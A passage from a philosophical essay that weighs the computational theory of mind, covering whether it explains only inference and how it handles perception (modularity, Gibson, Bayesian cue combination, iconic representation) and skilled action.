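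If computation is defined loosely, we learn very little from being told that the mind computes. John Searle complained that, on a loose enough definition, the wall behind his desk runs a word processor, because some pattern of movement among its molecules matches the program. Chalmers and others reply that the match must also cover what the system *would* have done with different inputs, and a wall doesn't respond to typing. This answers Searle, but it doesn't help to explain why a person's inferences tend to preserve truth, or why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, since a system can compute in this sense and have neither feature.

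The classical version of the computational theory explains concept learning, systematic thought and choice, and psychologists can test some of its consequences, such as the effect of a rule's form on how quickly people learn it. But it has rivals for almost everything it explains. Neural networks offer another account of concept learning, Smolensky's activity patterns and trained language models offer other ways to produce systematic thought, and Townsend and Busemeyer's models offer another account of choice.

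Fodor's argument works only if "computational" means the same thing throughout. If he means the broad version, his first premise is still nearly true, with the enactivists and some dynamical theorists as the main exceptions. But he can then conclude only that organisms have representations of some kind, which could be patterns of activity in a network. If he means the classical version, he can conclude that they have symbols with a syntax, but the premise is no longer true. A defender of the classical version can still argue that it best explains particular abilities, but she then has to compare it with its competitors one ability at a time. It may be the best explanation of deduction but not of reaching for a toy.

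## The objection that the theory explains only inference

To compare the classical version with its competitors one ability at a time, we have to decide which abilities it is supposed to explain, and many critics think there are few. According to the *scope objection*, the computational theory explains inference between propositions but leaves out or sidelines perception, action and emotion. The objection has no standard statement, and critics often mean different things by it. Fodor gave them plenty of material by ending *The Language of Thought* with a chapter on what his theory might not explain.

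### Fodor's own exclusions

Ennen (1995), in *Multiple Memory Systems*, reads that chapter as saying that a cognitive psychologist can hope to explain a mental state only if another mental state caused it and the two are connected through their content, as premises are connected to a conclusion.

Sensations and some beliefs fail the first condition. Fodor remarks, for example, that someone who eats enough oysters may come to believe that he is in pain, a belief caused by his stomach rather than by a train of thought.

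For the second condition, Fodor imagines a man who puts his watch on upside down to remind himself to send a friend a message. Later he notices the watch, and the message simply comes to mind. One thought has caused another, but the thought that his watch is upside down does not support the thought that he should send a friend a message. If he had instead heard and understood the words "send a message to your friend", their content would have reminded him. If he had worked out why his watch was upside down, he would have remembered by inference.

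Fodor suspected that such cases are common and probably include many of the ways emotions affect beliefs. A man who is angry about his pay may start to believe that his colleagues are lazy, although his anger is no evidence of this. Fodor also noted that writing poems, discovering laws and having good ideas don't feel like following rules, though he allowed that the feeling may mislead us. He wrote that some of the most systematic and interesting mental events may be ones whose causes cognitive psychologists cannot explain at all, so he did not think he was setting aside only "the occasional detritus of the mental life".

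These are large concessions, but Fodor left it to researchers to find out how many mental processes they cover. His conditions also apply to mental states, not kinds of behaviour, so they do not settle whether the theory covers a skill such as riding a bicycle.

### Skills and moods

Haugeland (1978), in *The nature and plausibility of Cognitivism*, addressed skills and moods directly. He defined cognitivism as, roughly, the view that only internal cognitive processes can explain intelligent behaviour, and he counted "rational thought in a very broad sense" as cognitive. He defended the view against the suspicion that it was unscientific. He thought cognitivists could be rigorous and empirical even though they treat inner states as meaningful and do not look for equations like those of physics. But he doubted whether they could account for everything intelligent people do.

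The computer scientist John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, replied the same year in *Comments on John Haugeland's "The Nature and Plausibility of Cognitivism"* (1978). He said he had long been a cognitivist but would not try to explain all mental phenomena cognitively.

His reply on skill depends on a distinction between two kinds of cognitivism. A *competence* cognitivist holds that the output of a mental process is related to its input as a conclusion is to its premises. A *performance* cognitivist holds that the mechanism actually deduces the output from the input. For example, where a tennis ball will land follows from its speed and direction, so a competence cognitivist can describe a player's skill in running there as if it were a deduction, however her brain finds the place. The objection that brains produce such results too quickly to be deducing them counts only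 against performance cognitivism.

McCarthy's distinction protects the description, but it can't help Fodor, because he needs his models to be literally true of what goes on inside people.

McCarthy considered moods the hardest of Haugeland's challenges. He asked readers to imagine that melancholy is just a high concentration of a chemical, "melancholine", in the blood, together with its effects. Melancholy people often stop thinking that their long-term goals are worth pursuing, and it is hard to see how a chemical, which isn't a premise, could change anyone's mind about that. McCarthy suggested that the chemical might make some sentences come to mind more often or more urgently, and hold others back. He also considered a rule such as "If I am melancholy, I should list things that might go wrong", but found it subjectively implausible.

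He still had to explain how a change in what comes to mind could reverse a conclusion. In ordinary deduction, adding premises never makes an earlier conclusion stop following. It can in circumscription, a method of jumping to conclusions that McCarthy was working on. The reasoner assumes that the only things of a certain kind are those whose existence follows from the sentences she is using. Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to apply for a new job. On a cheerful day she thinks of two obstacles, assumes there are no others, sees how to deal with both and decides to apply. On a melancholy day she also thinks of a third obstacle, which she can't deal with, and decides not to apply.

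On this account, Ruth reasons in the same way on both days, and her mood changes only what she reasons from. Like Fodor, the proposal places the effect of mood outside the part of the mind that a theory of inference explains. McCarthy admits that what enters consciousness would depend on a partly non-logical process. Supporters of the broad version can accept this, since a program can choose items at random, with odds that depend on the level of some chemical, and still be computing. The classical version explains what Ruth does with the third obstacle once she has thought of it, but not why she thought of it on only one of the days.

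### Omission, ranking and misdescription

People who say that the theory explains only inference may be making any of three complaints, and different evidence bears on each.

| Complaint | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Omission:** the theory does not cover perception, action or emotion. | Its models take what a person sees, does and feels as given. | Its models predict new facts about seeing, moving or feeling. |
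| **Ranking:** its defenders put reasoning above the rest of the mind without an argument. | Moods and skills change how people reason, in ways that their beliefs and desires don't predict. | Reasoning works in much the same way whatever a person's moods and skills. |
| **Misdescription:** the theory treats perception, action and emotion as inference, and they aren't. | People can gain or lose a skill independently of any beliefs about how to perform it. | People's mistakes follow the structure of the representations that the theory posits. |

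Several defenders of the theory accept that it leaves out parts of mental life, though they would call this a limit rather than a fault. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor's account of belief and thinking covers deduction, decision making and planning but not perception, motor control, imagination or dreaming. Its older entry on the language of thought says that the hypothesis "officially" does not cover experience or the senses, and that it could still be true if most of mental life, apart from the propositional attitudes, turned out to need no inner language.

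Other computationalists have drawn the boundary elsewhere. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Robert Harnish, who held that cognition is computation but emotional processes are not, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whose 1972 theory of problem solving did not explain sensory or motor processes in computational terms. Harnish's exclusion is bolder because a good computational theory of fear would prove it wrong, whereas a computational theory of vision would be compatible with everything Newell and Simon had written. The encyclopedia calls such differences relatively minor beside the disagreements about what computation is. They may be minor for someone defining computation, but they matter a great deal to anyone asking how much of the mind the theory explains.

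If Fodor narrows the theory's scope to exclude perception, findings about perception can't count against it, but they can't support it either. Perception was one of his three cases in 1975, and he cannot both keep that case and dismiss criticism of his account of perception as beside the point.

The complaint about ranking is about the theory's defenders. Haugeland's *Two Dogmas of Rationalism*, which remained unpublished for many years, defines cognitivism more strongly than he had in 1978, as the claim that the mind is "exhausted by the rational intellect". He thought this claim distorts the importance of love, integrity and commitment. Fodor didn't hold it, as the last chapter of his 1975 book makes clear.

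The objection applies better to the account in *Semantic engines* (Haugeland, 1981), which introduced the computational approach to new readers. In this account, sense organs and muscles are *transducers*, devices that convert physical events into symbols or symbols into physical events. When a rabbit runs past, an input transducer adds a symbol that means there is a rabbit, and thinking begins. Most of what we want to know about seeing a rabbit therefore happens in the transducer, which the theory does not explain. Fodor's account of perception avoids this criticism because it includes a great deal of computation between light reaching the eye and the recognition of a rabbit.

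Studying reasoning first is no mistake if reasoning can be studied separately, but Ennen draws on philosophers who deny that it can. Hubert Dreyfus, interpreting Martin Heidegger, contrasts people absorbed in what they are doing with people who stand back and consider their options. A cook busy with dinner reaches for a knife without thinking about it. She can also stop and plan the next course, but on this view her planning depends on skills that planning did not produce. If that is right, a theory that leaves out skill cannot fully explain reasoning either. Haugeland discusses a similar worry about emotion, that nothing can really have beliefs unless it cares about something. He finds this one less convincing, because a robot that seemed sympathetic, embarrassed or offended would be hard to dismiss as an unfeeling machine.

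Ennen accepts, for the sake of argument, that Fodor explains reasoning, but she holds that cognitivists either overlook skills "altogether" or misconstrue them as the manipulation of representations. Her complaint is mainly about the second error, and her main example is Fodor's account of how people tie their shoes, from an article he wrote before *The Language of Thought*. A little man in the head fetches a book called *Tying One's Shoes*, reads the first instruction and presses a button that makes the left hand take hold of one end of the lace. He continues until he reaches the word "end". Fodor meant the little man as a joke, but he did think that the nervous system carries out such instructions, by breaking them down into operations so simple that it makes no sense to ask how it performs them.

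Most people cannot state the instructions for tying a shoe. Fodor answered that they know them tacitly. He argued that if the best machine simulation of a person tying a shoe follows certain instructions, and like effects have like causes, then we may infer that the person follows them too. Ennen replies that several programs could tie the same knot. She adds that if "best" means most efficient, we have little reason to expect people to use the best program, because evolution adapts what already exists and does not design brains from scratch. These are good objections to the inference from machines to people, but they don't show that shoe-tying involves no representations. To support that claim, Ennen relies on evidence that the brain has separate memory systems for facts and for skills.

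Ennen also points out that we have no common-sense explanation of skills for Fodor's theory to vindicate. We ordinarily say that Pat ties her shoes because she thinks loose laces are dangerous, and the theory can turn this into a computation over beliefs and desires, but we have no everyday account of how her fingers make the knot. Ennen thinks philosophers and psychologists extended the theory to skills partly because they saw behaviourism as the only alternative, and behaviourism was out of favour. If she is right, the apparent lack of a rival did some harm by encouraging this extension.

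A critic cannot object both that the theory leaves out a process, such as tying shoes, and that it misdescribes that process. Which objection applies also depends on the theorist, because Newell and Simon left movement out of their account and Fodor included it in his.

### Two meanings of "peripheral"

Critics sometimes object that the computational theory treats perception as peripheral. In Fodor's technical sense, a *peripheral system* is one that handles input to the mind or output from it, and the term doesn't imply that the system is unimportant. Peter Carruthers's *On Fodor's Problem* lists perception, language processing and motor control as peripheral systems in this sense. Fodor contrasted peripheral systems with *central processes*, which fix beliefs and make plans and can draw on anything a person knows.

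Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, wrote that psychologists had made their most important discoveries about the mechanisms of perception, and that so little was known about the higher processes that it was hard even to list them. He thought psychologists had made more progress on perception because a perceptual system consults only a limited store of information, so they could study it without a theory of the whole mind. He concluded that mainstream cognitive science had the mind's architecture "almost exactly backwards". In later work he held that only the peripheral processes are computational.

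Fodor treated perception as peripheral, but he thought his theory explained it better than it explained thinking. If he was right, critics who say that the theory covers inference and neglects perception have it nearly backwards. They can reply that Fodor gets this result by stretching the word "inference" to cover processes in the nervous system that do not involve the person's beliefs. The wider use seems legitimate, but it means that the theory could explain hearing as inference without explaining reasoning.

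The division between peripheral and central systems also has weaknesses. Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, quotes Chomsky, who saw no clear line between perceptual and motor systems on one side and cognitive faculties on the other. Emotion is hard to place because fear is neither an input system like vision nor an output system like the control of the hands, and being afraid is not the same as forming a belief or making a plan.

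### A theory of cognition or a theory of mind

Fodor's first premise was about cognition rather than the whole mind. It was that only computational models of cognition are remotely plausible. In a late passage that McGinn quotes in *Fodor's RTM*, Fodor still claimed only that causal interactions among mental representations make up "cognitive processes", and added that otherwise "we really are entirely in the dark".

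The scope objection therefore weakens the 1975 argument less than it may seem to. Fodor concluded that organisms have a system of representations, and a single domain is enough to establish that. If Ruth needs representations to choose between the bus and walking, then she has them, however her fear works. The objection does block the further conclusion that the mind is literally a computing system. A theory can be the only one we have of inference without being a theory of the whole mind, just as a theory of digestion is not a theory of the whole body.

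Some definitions of the theory allow that it may not cover every mental process. The Stanford Encyclopedia's main entry on the theory defines computationalists as people who accept it "at least as applied to certain important mental processes". Few critics would dispute such a modest claim, although they might ask who decides which processes are important.

Restricting the premise to cognition also risks making the no-rival claim nearly true by definition. In the last chapter of his 1975 book, Fodor placed the upside-down watch and much of emotion outside cognitive psychology because the causes in those cases do not work through content. If "cognition" just means whatever works through content, then any process that turned out not to be computational would not count as cognition. The claim is empirical only if we first identify cognition in some other way. Fodor did this with the three cases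 in his opening chapter, and a rival theory of any of them would count against him.

Fodor's supporters can also reply that a theory can advance a science without explaining everything. Steven Horst makes a good case for this kind of reply in *Symbols, Computation* (2012). He compares psychology with chemistry, which made progress through the periodic table and rules about how substances combine. Connecting chemistry to metallurgy and genetics above it, and to the physics of electrons below, was a further kind of progress. Horst thinks computation may likewise give psychologists the mathematics they need to describe how mental states affect one another and behaviour, even if it solves none of the old philosophical problems about the mind. But he presents computational psychology as one research programme among several, with competitors that use information theory or neural networks, so a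 supporter who adopts his defence has to give up the claim that the theory has no rival.

The reply is fair when researchers claim to explain only the domain they have studied, and when what they leave out has little effect there. Newell and Simon could give people printed puzzles and ignore how people saw the page, since anyone who can read the puzzle starts with the same information. A psychologist who wants to explain why Ruth did not apply for the job cannot ignore her mood, because it may have determined which obstacles she thought about.

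## Perception

Fodor thought that perception is largely inference. If he was right, a theory of inference covers perception too, although perceptual systems are peripheral in his technical sense.

Fodor's case starts from a mismatch between what reaches the senses and what people perceive. A post one metre tall and ten metres away casts an image on the retina of the same height as a post two metres tall and twenty metres away. Yet people can usually see roughly how tall a post is, and it doesn't seem to shrink as they back away from it. The image alone doesn't determine the height, so the perceiver must contribute something. Psychologists and linguists call this a *poverty of the stimulus* argument. Fodor admits that nobody knows how to measure the information in question, which makes it hard to prove such arguments sound, but he thinks examples like this one have persuaded almost everybody.

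### Seeing as unconscious inference

Shading shows what the perceiver might contribute. Someone looks at a photograph of a wall and sees a round bump on it. On the inferential view, her visual system gets there in three steps:

1. The patch is bright at the top and dark at the bottom.
2. Light comes from above.
3. So the patch bulges outwards.

A dent lit from below would produce the same pattern, so the conclusion could be false even if the first step is right. It is just the better hypothesis, because light usually comes from above. This kind of inference is called abduction. If she turns the photograph upside down, she sees a dent instead of a bump. She is unaware of relying on anything like step 2, which is why Helmholtz called such inferences unconscious.

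### Why knowing better doesn't help

Many psychologists of the 1960s and 1970s thought that if perception is inference, a perceiver can use anything she knows as a premise. In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor argued that they had failed to distinguish whether a process is inferential from whether it can use everything the perceiver knows.

Fodor placed perception between reflexes and decisions such as choosing a chess move. A reflex involves no inference and takes no account of what the person believes or wants. If an old friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink, even if you are certain that he would never hurt you. Choosing a chess move involves reasoning and depends on nearly everything the player believes about the game and her opponent. Perception involves inference too, but it is *encapsulated*, meaning that it has no access to most of what the person knows.

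His shortest argument for this was the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines of equal length have short fins at each end, which slant back over one line, as on an arrow, and outwards from the other. The line with the outward fins looks longer, and neither measuring the lines nor wanting the illusion to go away changes that. Fodor thought animals were better off with perception that works this way, because "prejudiced and wishful seeing makes for dead animals".

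The psychologist Jerome Bruner had noticed the same stubbornness years earlier, but he treated it as a detail that should not distract from what perception and thought have in common. Fodor thought it showed how the mind is built. Inferences need premises, so a perceptual system must have some background information, such as the direction light usually comes from, but it need not have all the information the person has. Fodor pictured a *module* as a special-purpose computer that can use only the current input and its own database.

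Fodor listed nine features that modules tend to have. For example, they work fast, a person cannot switch them off, and they break down in characteristic ways. Some of his evidence came from people with brain damage. People with aphasia lose some of their ability to use language, and people with agnosia fail to recognise things they can see, but many of their other abilities survive.

There is strong evidence that perception is encapsulated from what a person learns in a moment, but weaker evidence that it is encapsulated from what she learns over years. In the 1960s Marshall Segall and his colleagues found that the strength of the Müller-Lyer illusion varied widely between societies, and that San foragers in southern Africa hardly saw it. One explanation is that people who grow up among rectangular buildings learn to see certain angles as corners. Such learning can't fully explain the illusion,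 since a team that included Pawan Sinha reported in 2015 that Indian children saw it soon after surgery first gave them sight. But perceptual assumptions can change with practice. Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Marc Ernst found in 2004 that people who had handled shaded objects lit from an unusual direction began to see other shapes as if the light came from nearer that direction. Fodor can accept this if the new assumption enters the database through slow training rather than by the person being told about it.

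### Gibson's alternative

James Gibson denied that the stimulus is poor. He thought psychologists had been studying the wrong stimulus, a still image on the retina, when observers move around in light that has bounced off surfaces on every side. If an object on level ground is taller than the observer's eye height, for example, the horizon crosses it at that height. If her eyes are 1.6 metres above the ground and the horizon crosses a tree a quarter of the way up, the tree is 6.4 metres tall, however far away it is. She can tell a short post nearby from a taller one farther away in the same way, because the horizon passes above the shorter post and crosses the taller one four-fifths of the way up.

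The ratio stays the same as she walks towards the tree, which makes it an invariant in Gibson's sense. He held that perceivers "pick up" invariants directly, without memory, inference or mental representations. In his view, they also perceive *affordances*, which are properties that concern what an animal can do with a thing, such as being edible or providing shelter.

In *How direct is visual perception?* (1981), Fodor and Pylyshyn developed the complaint Fodor had made in 1975 about detecting the invariant *bottle*. The art historian Bernard Berenson could tell by looking whether a painting was a genuine Leonardo. All genuine Leonardos and no other paintings have the property of having been painted by Leonardo, so we could say that Berenson picked up that property, but this explains nothing. To avoid such empty explanations, Gibson needs to restrict what perceivers can pick up, and Fodor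 and Pylyshyn argue that every adequate restriction brings inference back.

If perceivers pick up only properties of light, they can pick up the ratio of one to four but not the height of the tree, so they must somehow get from one to the other. Perceivers also recognise things from very incomplete samples of light. Someone who sees the front of a house takes it to be a house, although the front of a film set would have sent her the same light. She could have walked round the back to find out which it was, but she didn't need to. In both cases the perceiver goes beyond what she has picked up, and Fodor and Pylyshyn call that inference.

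Gibson's supporters Turvey, Shaw and colleagues replied the same year that Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that animals could perceive affordances directly if laws of nature connected those affordances to patterns in the light. The dispute is then about whether there are such laws. This reply works better for the tree than for the Leonardo, because no law connects patterns of light to Leonardo. On flat ground the ratio does fix the tree's height, and evolution could have connected an animal's eyes to its legs in a way that exploits this, without any intermediate step that deserves to be called a premise.

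Illusions are harder for Gibson to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis* finds Fodor and Pylyshyn convincing here, because a theory that posits representations can treat an illusion as a false representation. Favela and a co-author reply that the problem of illusion disappears once we consider a creature actively engaged with its surroundings. That seems right for tricks that work only on a motionless observer looking through a peephole. But the lines of a Müller-Lyer figure still look unequal to someone who walks about in front of it and runs her finger along both of them.

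Fodor and Pylyshyn thought much of what Gibson said was true and important if psychologists read it as an addition to their own approach. The more information the light carries, the less a perceiver has to assume. Psychologists can then measure how much she does assume.

### Putting numbers on perception

Psychologists now often state Helmholtz's idea in terms of probability. Suppose Ruth looks at a small box while holding it between her finger and thumb. She estimates its width as 10 cm by sight and 12 cm by touch. If she judged the same box repeatedly, her estimates from each sense would scatter, and their *variance* measures how widely. In this example, the variance is 1 for sight and 3 for touch.

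The reliability of a sense is one divided by its variance, so it is 1 for sight and 1/3 for touch. Each sense gets a weight equal to its share of the total reliability:

> weight of sight = 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75
>
> weight of touch = (1/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 0.25
>
> estimate = 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 12 = 10.5 cm
>
> variance = 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75

| Strategy | Estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the more reliable sense | 10 cm | 1 |
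| Take the simple average | 11 cm | 1 |
| Weight each sense by its reliability | 10.5 cm | 0.75 |

Ruth's estimate is more precise with both senses than with sight alone, but only if she weights them properly. The simple average gives touch too much influence and is no more precise than sight alone. If dim light raised the variance of sight to 9, touch would get three-quarters of the weight and the estimate would move to 11.5 cm.

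10.5 cm is also the most probable width according to Bayes' theorem if the errors of the two senses are independent and follow bell curves, and if all widths were equally likely beforehand. Background information enters the calculation in the same way as an estimate from another sense. If boxes of this kind average 9 cm with a variance of 1.5, the best estimate falls to 10 cm and its variance to 0.5. The average width plays the same role as the assumption that light comes from above in the bump example.

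Marc Ernst and Martin Banks ran the classic test of this model in 2002. Their observers judged the height of a raised ridge, about 5.5 cm from edge to edge. They saw it in a mirror as a three-dimensional image made of dots, and felt it with a finger and thumb attached to devices that pushed back as a real ridge would. Observers could not see their hand, so the experimenters could make the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 mm. The experimenters could also make sight less reliable by scattering the dots in depth.

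Observers first judged which of two ridges was taller using one sense at a time. By touch, they could reliably notice a difference of about 8.5 per cent. By sight, they could notice a difference of about 4 per cent when the image was clear and 20 per cent when it was noisiest. From these results the model predicts, without further adjustment, that the weight of sight should drop from roughly 0.82 to 0.15 as the noise increases. When observers used both senses, their judgements moved from the seen height towards the felt height much as predicted, and they noticed smaller differences than with either sense alone. The noise changed randomly between trials, so the weights must have adjusted within the one second that each ridge was present.

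### Is perception Bayesian?

One reasonable objection to Bayesian models is that they can fit almost anything if the modeller chooses the background assumptions after seeing the results. This doesn't apply to Ernst and Banks, who measured how reliable each sense was beforehand. In most later experiments, people also combined information from their senses, but not always as well as possible.

Allen and Goldreich (2026), in *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, tested touch by itself. Thirty-four people felt coin-like disks that they couldn't see and said which of two was larger. They could use three cues: the distance between finger and thumb, the dent that the disk's edge made in the fingertip, and the dent it made in the tip of the thumb. The researchers compared each person's judgements with the three strategies in the table. Weighting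 by reliability was the best match for 8 of 12 people in the first experiment, 8 of 11 in the second and 10 of 11 in the third.

Most of the evidence comes from the third experiment. In the first two, the sources of information always agreed, which makes the strategies hard to tell apart. Allen and Goldreich simulated a test of that kind with a thousand participants who used only their best source, and the method wrongly classified 516 of them as weighting the sources by reliability. The third experiment used disks that weren't quite round, so the spread of the fingers indicated one size and the fingertips another. In simulations of that test, the method made the same mistake 157 times in a thousand.

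People judging weight did less well. In *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements*, 24 of 30 participants were more precise with sight and touch together than with their better sense alone, but the group was less precise than the model predicts. *Correctly establishing evidence for cue combination via gains in sensory precision* explains why it matters to compare each person with their own better sense. Suppose Ann's variance is 1 for sight and 3 for touch, and Bob's is 3 for sight and 1 for touch. Their average variance is 2 for each sense. If both ignore their worse sense when both senses are available, their average variance is 1, and it looks as if they have combined the two.

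Combining the senses is not always sensible. *Amputees but not healthy subjects optimally integrate non-spatially matched visuo-tactile stimuli* reports that people with intact limbs fell short of the model when what they saw and what they felt were in different places. An ideal reasoner would also hesitate to merge the two, since they may well come from different objects.

In simple tasks like these, people's judgments are often close to those calculated with Bayes' theorem. This is good evidence that perceptual systems take account of how reliable their information is, but much weaker evidence that all of perception is Bayesian.

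### Whether this is inference in Fodor's sense

A classical machine could store numerals for Ruth's two estimates and their variances and do the arithmetic symbol by symbol. But Ernst and Banks suggested another way to get the same answer, using groups of neurons in which each neuron responds most strongly to a particular size. In the invented figures below, sight produces a sharp peak at 10 cm and touch a flatter one at 12 cm. Another group multiplies the two responses.

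| Preferred width | 9 cm | 10 cm | 11 cm | 12 cm | 13 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to sight | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Response to touch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Product | 4 | 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 |

The products are highest at 10 and 11 cm and fall off equally on both sides, so their centre is 10.5 cm. Sight has more influence because its responses have a sharper peak, and nothing in the process stores a variance or calculates a weight. The editorial *Multisensory integration* describes newer work by Vincent Billock and colleagues, who show that a type of neuron that one sense can suppress could produce a similar weighting.

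The experiments can't distinguish the numerals from the neurons, because both give 10.5 cm. The experiments support what McCarthy calls competence cognitivism about perception, since people's judgements are close to what the evidence warrants. Fodor's argument also requires that the visual system derive one representation from others by rules that apply to their syntax.

The Müller-Lyer illusion also poses a problem for the view that perception is inference. If inference means moving from some propositional attitudes to another that they support, a viewer who infers that one line is longer should believe it. But a viewer who has measured the lines believes they are equal, even though one still looks longer, and nobody would accuse her of contradicting herself. Fodor can answer that the inference takes place inside the perceptual module, which passes on a hypothesis that the person can reject.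 This answer is coherent, but it separates perception from the belief schema on which he built his account of the mind, and it leaves open whether the module computes with anything like sentences.

### Pictures in the head

Fodor had long accepted that people have mental images, but in 1975 he denied that images could be thoughts. He argued that a picture of a man climbing a hill could equally be a picture of a man sliding down it backwards, so it is neither true nor false until somebody adds a description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many philosophers now dispute this.

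In "The Revenge of the Given" (2007), Fodor argued that early vision uses representations that are not sentence-like at all. His argument, which Balog sets out in *Jerry Fodor on non-conceptual content* (2009), depends on the claim that any part of a picture depicts part of what the whole picture depicts. Fodor calls this the picture principle.

Fodor calls a representation *iconic* if every part of it represents part of what the whole represents. A photograph of three giraffes is iconic because any piece cut from it shows part of the scene. He calls sentence-like representations *discursive*. If the sentence "there are three giraffes" is cut at arbitrary points, most of the pieces represent nothing. A thinker needs the concept of a giraffe to use the sentence, whereas a camera can take the photograph without any concepts.

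Fodor's evidence concerns speed. Suppose you want to know whether anyone in a university department has red hair. With a list of names and hair colours, the search takes longer the more people there are. He calls this an *item effect*. With a group photograph, you could cover it with a filter that lets only reddish light through, and the size of the group would hardly matter. So the absence of an item effect in a mental process is a sign that the process uses icons.

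Fodor found such a process in experiments by the psychologist Béla Julesz. Julesz showed each eye an array of randomly placed dots, identical except that he had shifted some of the dots in one array slightly sideways. Viewers saw the shifted region floating in front of or behind the rest. To produce this effect, the visual system must register which dots have moved, yet viewers get the illusion as easily with thousands of dots as with a few. Fodor concluded that the visual system in effect lays one image over the other instead of describing the dots one by one.

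The absence of an item effect is suggestive, but a machine that checked every entry on a list at once would show none either, so the result may reflect parallel processing rather than format. Balog adds that the early states of vision might be neither discursive nor iconic, and that it is unclear what counts as a part of a brain event. She also points out a problem within Fodor's theory. At some stage an icon has to give rise to the belief that there is a raised square, but Fodor holds that transitions that respect meaning are computations over syntax, and icons have no syntax.

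Only the classical version has this problem. Computers process images, and in 1976 David Marr and Tomaso Poggio showed how a network of simple units could find the hidden shape in Julesz's dots by comparing the two arrays. Someone who holds the broad version can count that as computation.

Fodor confined icons to an early, unconscious stage of vision. Burnston (2020), in *Fodor on imagistic mental representations*, doubts that they are limited to that stage. He cites evidence that people acquire image-like representations through perceptual learning and use them directly to categorize things. If so, a birdwatcher might judge that a bird is a robin without her visual system first producing a description of it. Burnston recommends a computational theory of limited scope, on which only some mental processes operate on sentence-like representations. Heck (2007), in *Are There Different Kinds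 of Content?*, keeps perception close to reasoning in a different way, holding that a perception can stand in a rational relation to a belief even if its content is not conceptual. We could then still speak of inference from what a person sees, but it would not be the shape-matching kind.

### Block's case against sentences in perception

Ned Block goes much further than Fodor in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), arguing that perception is by its nature iconic, nonconceptual and nonpropositional, and that this distinguishes it from thought. He applies this to the perception of faces and causation as well as to the earliest stages of perception. He also accepts that thought can affect what people see, which Fodor mostly denied. For Block, the border lies in the format of the representations, so it remains even when thought influences perception.

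Babies look longer at the odd colour out in an array, so they evidently see colours. But at the same age they don't learn simple regularities about colour, and they don't seem to notice when an object changes colour behind a screen. Block infers that they see colours without being able to think about them. He also argues from mental imagery. When people compare two drawings of a shape, they take longer the further they have to turn one in imagination to match the other, as if they were turning a picture. Block thinks that images and perceptions involve the same kind of representation.

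Neither argument is conclusive. The infants may have a concept of colour but not use it to keep track of objects, and imagery could use only some of the mechanisms of sight. Gross, in *Iconicity, 2nd-Order Isomorphism, and Perceptual Categorization*, describes how Block identifies perception by a group of symptoms. One is adaptation, as when a white wall looks greenish after you stare at something red. Block thinks the format of perception explains why these symptoms occur together, and Gross criticises the claim that being iconic is part of what perception is.

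Other critics object to what Block says about thought. Beck argues in *Between Perception and Thought* that some thinking has the same format as some perception, and he prefers to draw the border by whether a state depends on a present stimulus. Christopher Hill's *On Block's delineation of the border between seeing and thinking* (2024) similarly maintains that large stretches of cognition depend on icons. If they are right, Block's border is in the wrong place. Perception would be no more like a language, but the classical version would face a further problem, since image-like representations would occur in thinking too.

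Fodor's argument would be better placed to meet the objection if perception itself contained sentence-like structure. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue in *The best game in town* that it does, citing evidence that people keep track of a seen object separately from its colour and shape. Block (2023), in *Perception is iconic; cognition is discursive*, answers that the confusion arises because psychologists use the term "object file" for both perceptual and conceptual representations. Chaz Firestone and Ian Phillips, reviewing Block's book in *Seeing fast and thinking slow*, still ask whether icons can account for everything that vision represents.

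### Which complaint survives

The charge that the theory omits perception is hard to sustain. Ernst and Banks used a computational model to correctly predict how far people's judgements would shift when the image became noisier. The model leaves out what it is like for Ruth to see the box, but the theory's models of reasoning also leave out what it is like to think. Fodor himself believed psychologists understood perception better than thought.

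The charge of misdescription is more serious, but its force depends on the version of the theory. It fails against the broad version, because the best models of shading, depth and size are all computational, but it has considerable force against the classical version when applied to vision and touch. Those models work with quantities, probabilities and arrays of points, and nobody has had to give them anything like the syntax of "if P then Q" to make them fit. The classical version still has a good explanation of how we hear speech, because a listener who understands "the dog bit the boy" has to recover its grammatical structure.

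## Action

Fodor's model of choice ends when Ruth decides to walk to the station. She still has to tie her shoes, stand up, put one foot in front of the other, and adjust each movement when the pavement turns out to be slippery.

### A book of instructions

Fodor had tried to explain such movements seven years before *The Language of Thought*. *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (Fodor, 1968) treated tying one's shoes as the execution of stored instructions, which a little man in the head reads from a book. The obvious complaint is that the little man must already know how to take hold of a lace. Fodor answered by adding more little men. The first telephones a shop foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces, who directs workers with jobs as simple as looking for traces of lace or bending the fingers of the left hand. Fodor admitted that the little men stood in for mechanisms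 that no correct theory had yet specified, but he thought the explanation lay in the instructions.

The instructions can explain the order of the steps, but not how well someone carries them out. According to Fodor, a man who speaks Latin well follows the same instructions as a man who speaks it badly. If speaking well needed its own instructions, following those well would need a further set, and so on without end. Fodor avoids this regress, but his instructions then can't explain most of what we mean by skill. A six-year-old and her mother may tie a shoe by the same steps, though the mother does it in a few seconds without looking. On his account, that difference lies in the mechanisms he left to the little men.

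In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind trained a neural network to tie shoelaces with two robot arms. It learned from recordings of people operating the arms remotely, rather than from a list of steps. Fodor argued that the best machine simulation shows how people tie their shoes. If he is right, the network is some evidence that people don't follow a list either. But Ennen's objection, that several programs could tie the same knot, applies here too.

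### Dreyfus on skill

Hubert Dreyfus thought that people rely on instructions mainly while they are learning. Dreyfus (2002), in *Intelligence without representation*, describes how a driver improves in five stages:

1. The novice changes into second gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour.
2. The advanced beginner also listens to the engine, and changes up when it seems to be racing.
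3. The competent driver, leaving a motorway, considers her speed and the road surface and decides whether she is going too fast.
4. The proficient driver sees at once that she is going too fast, but still has to decide what to do about it.
5. The expert slows down by the right amount without comparing alternatives.

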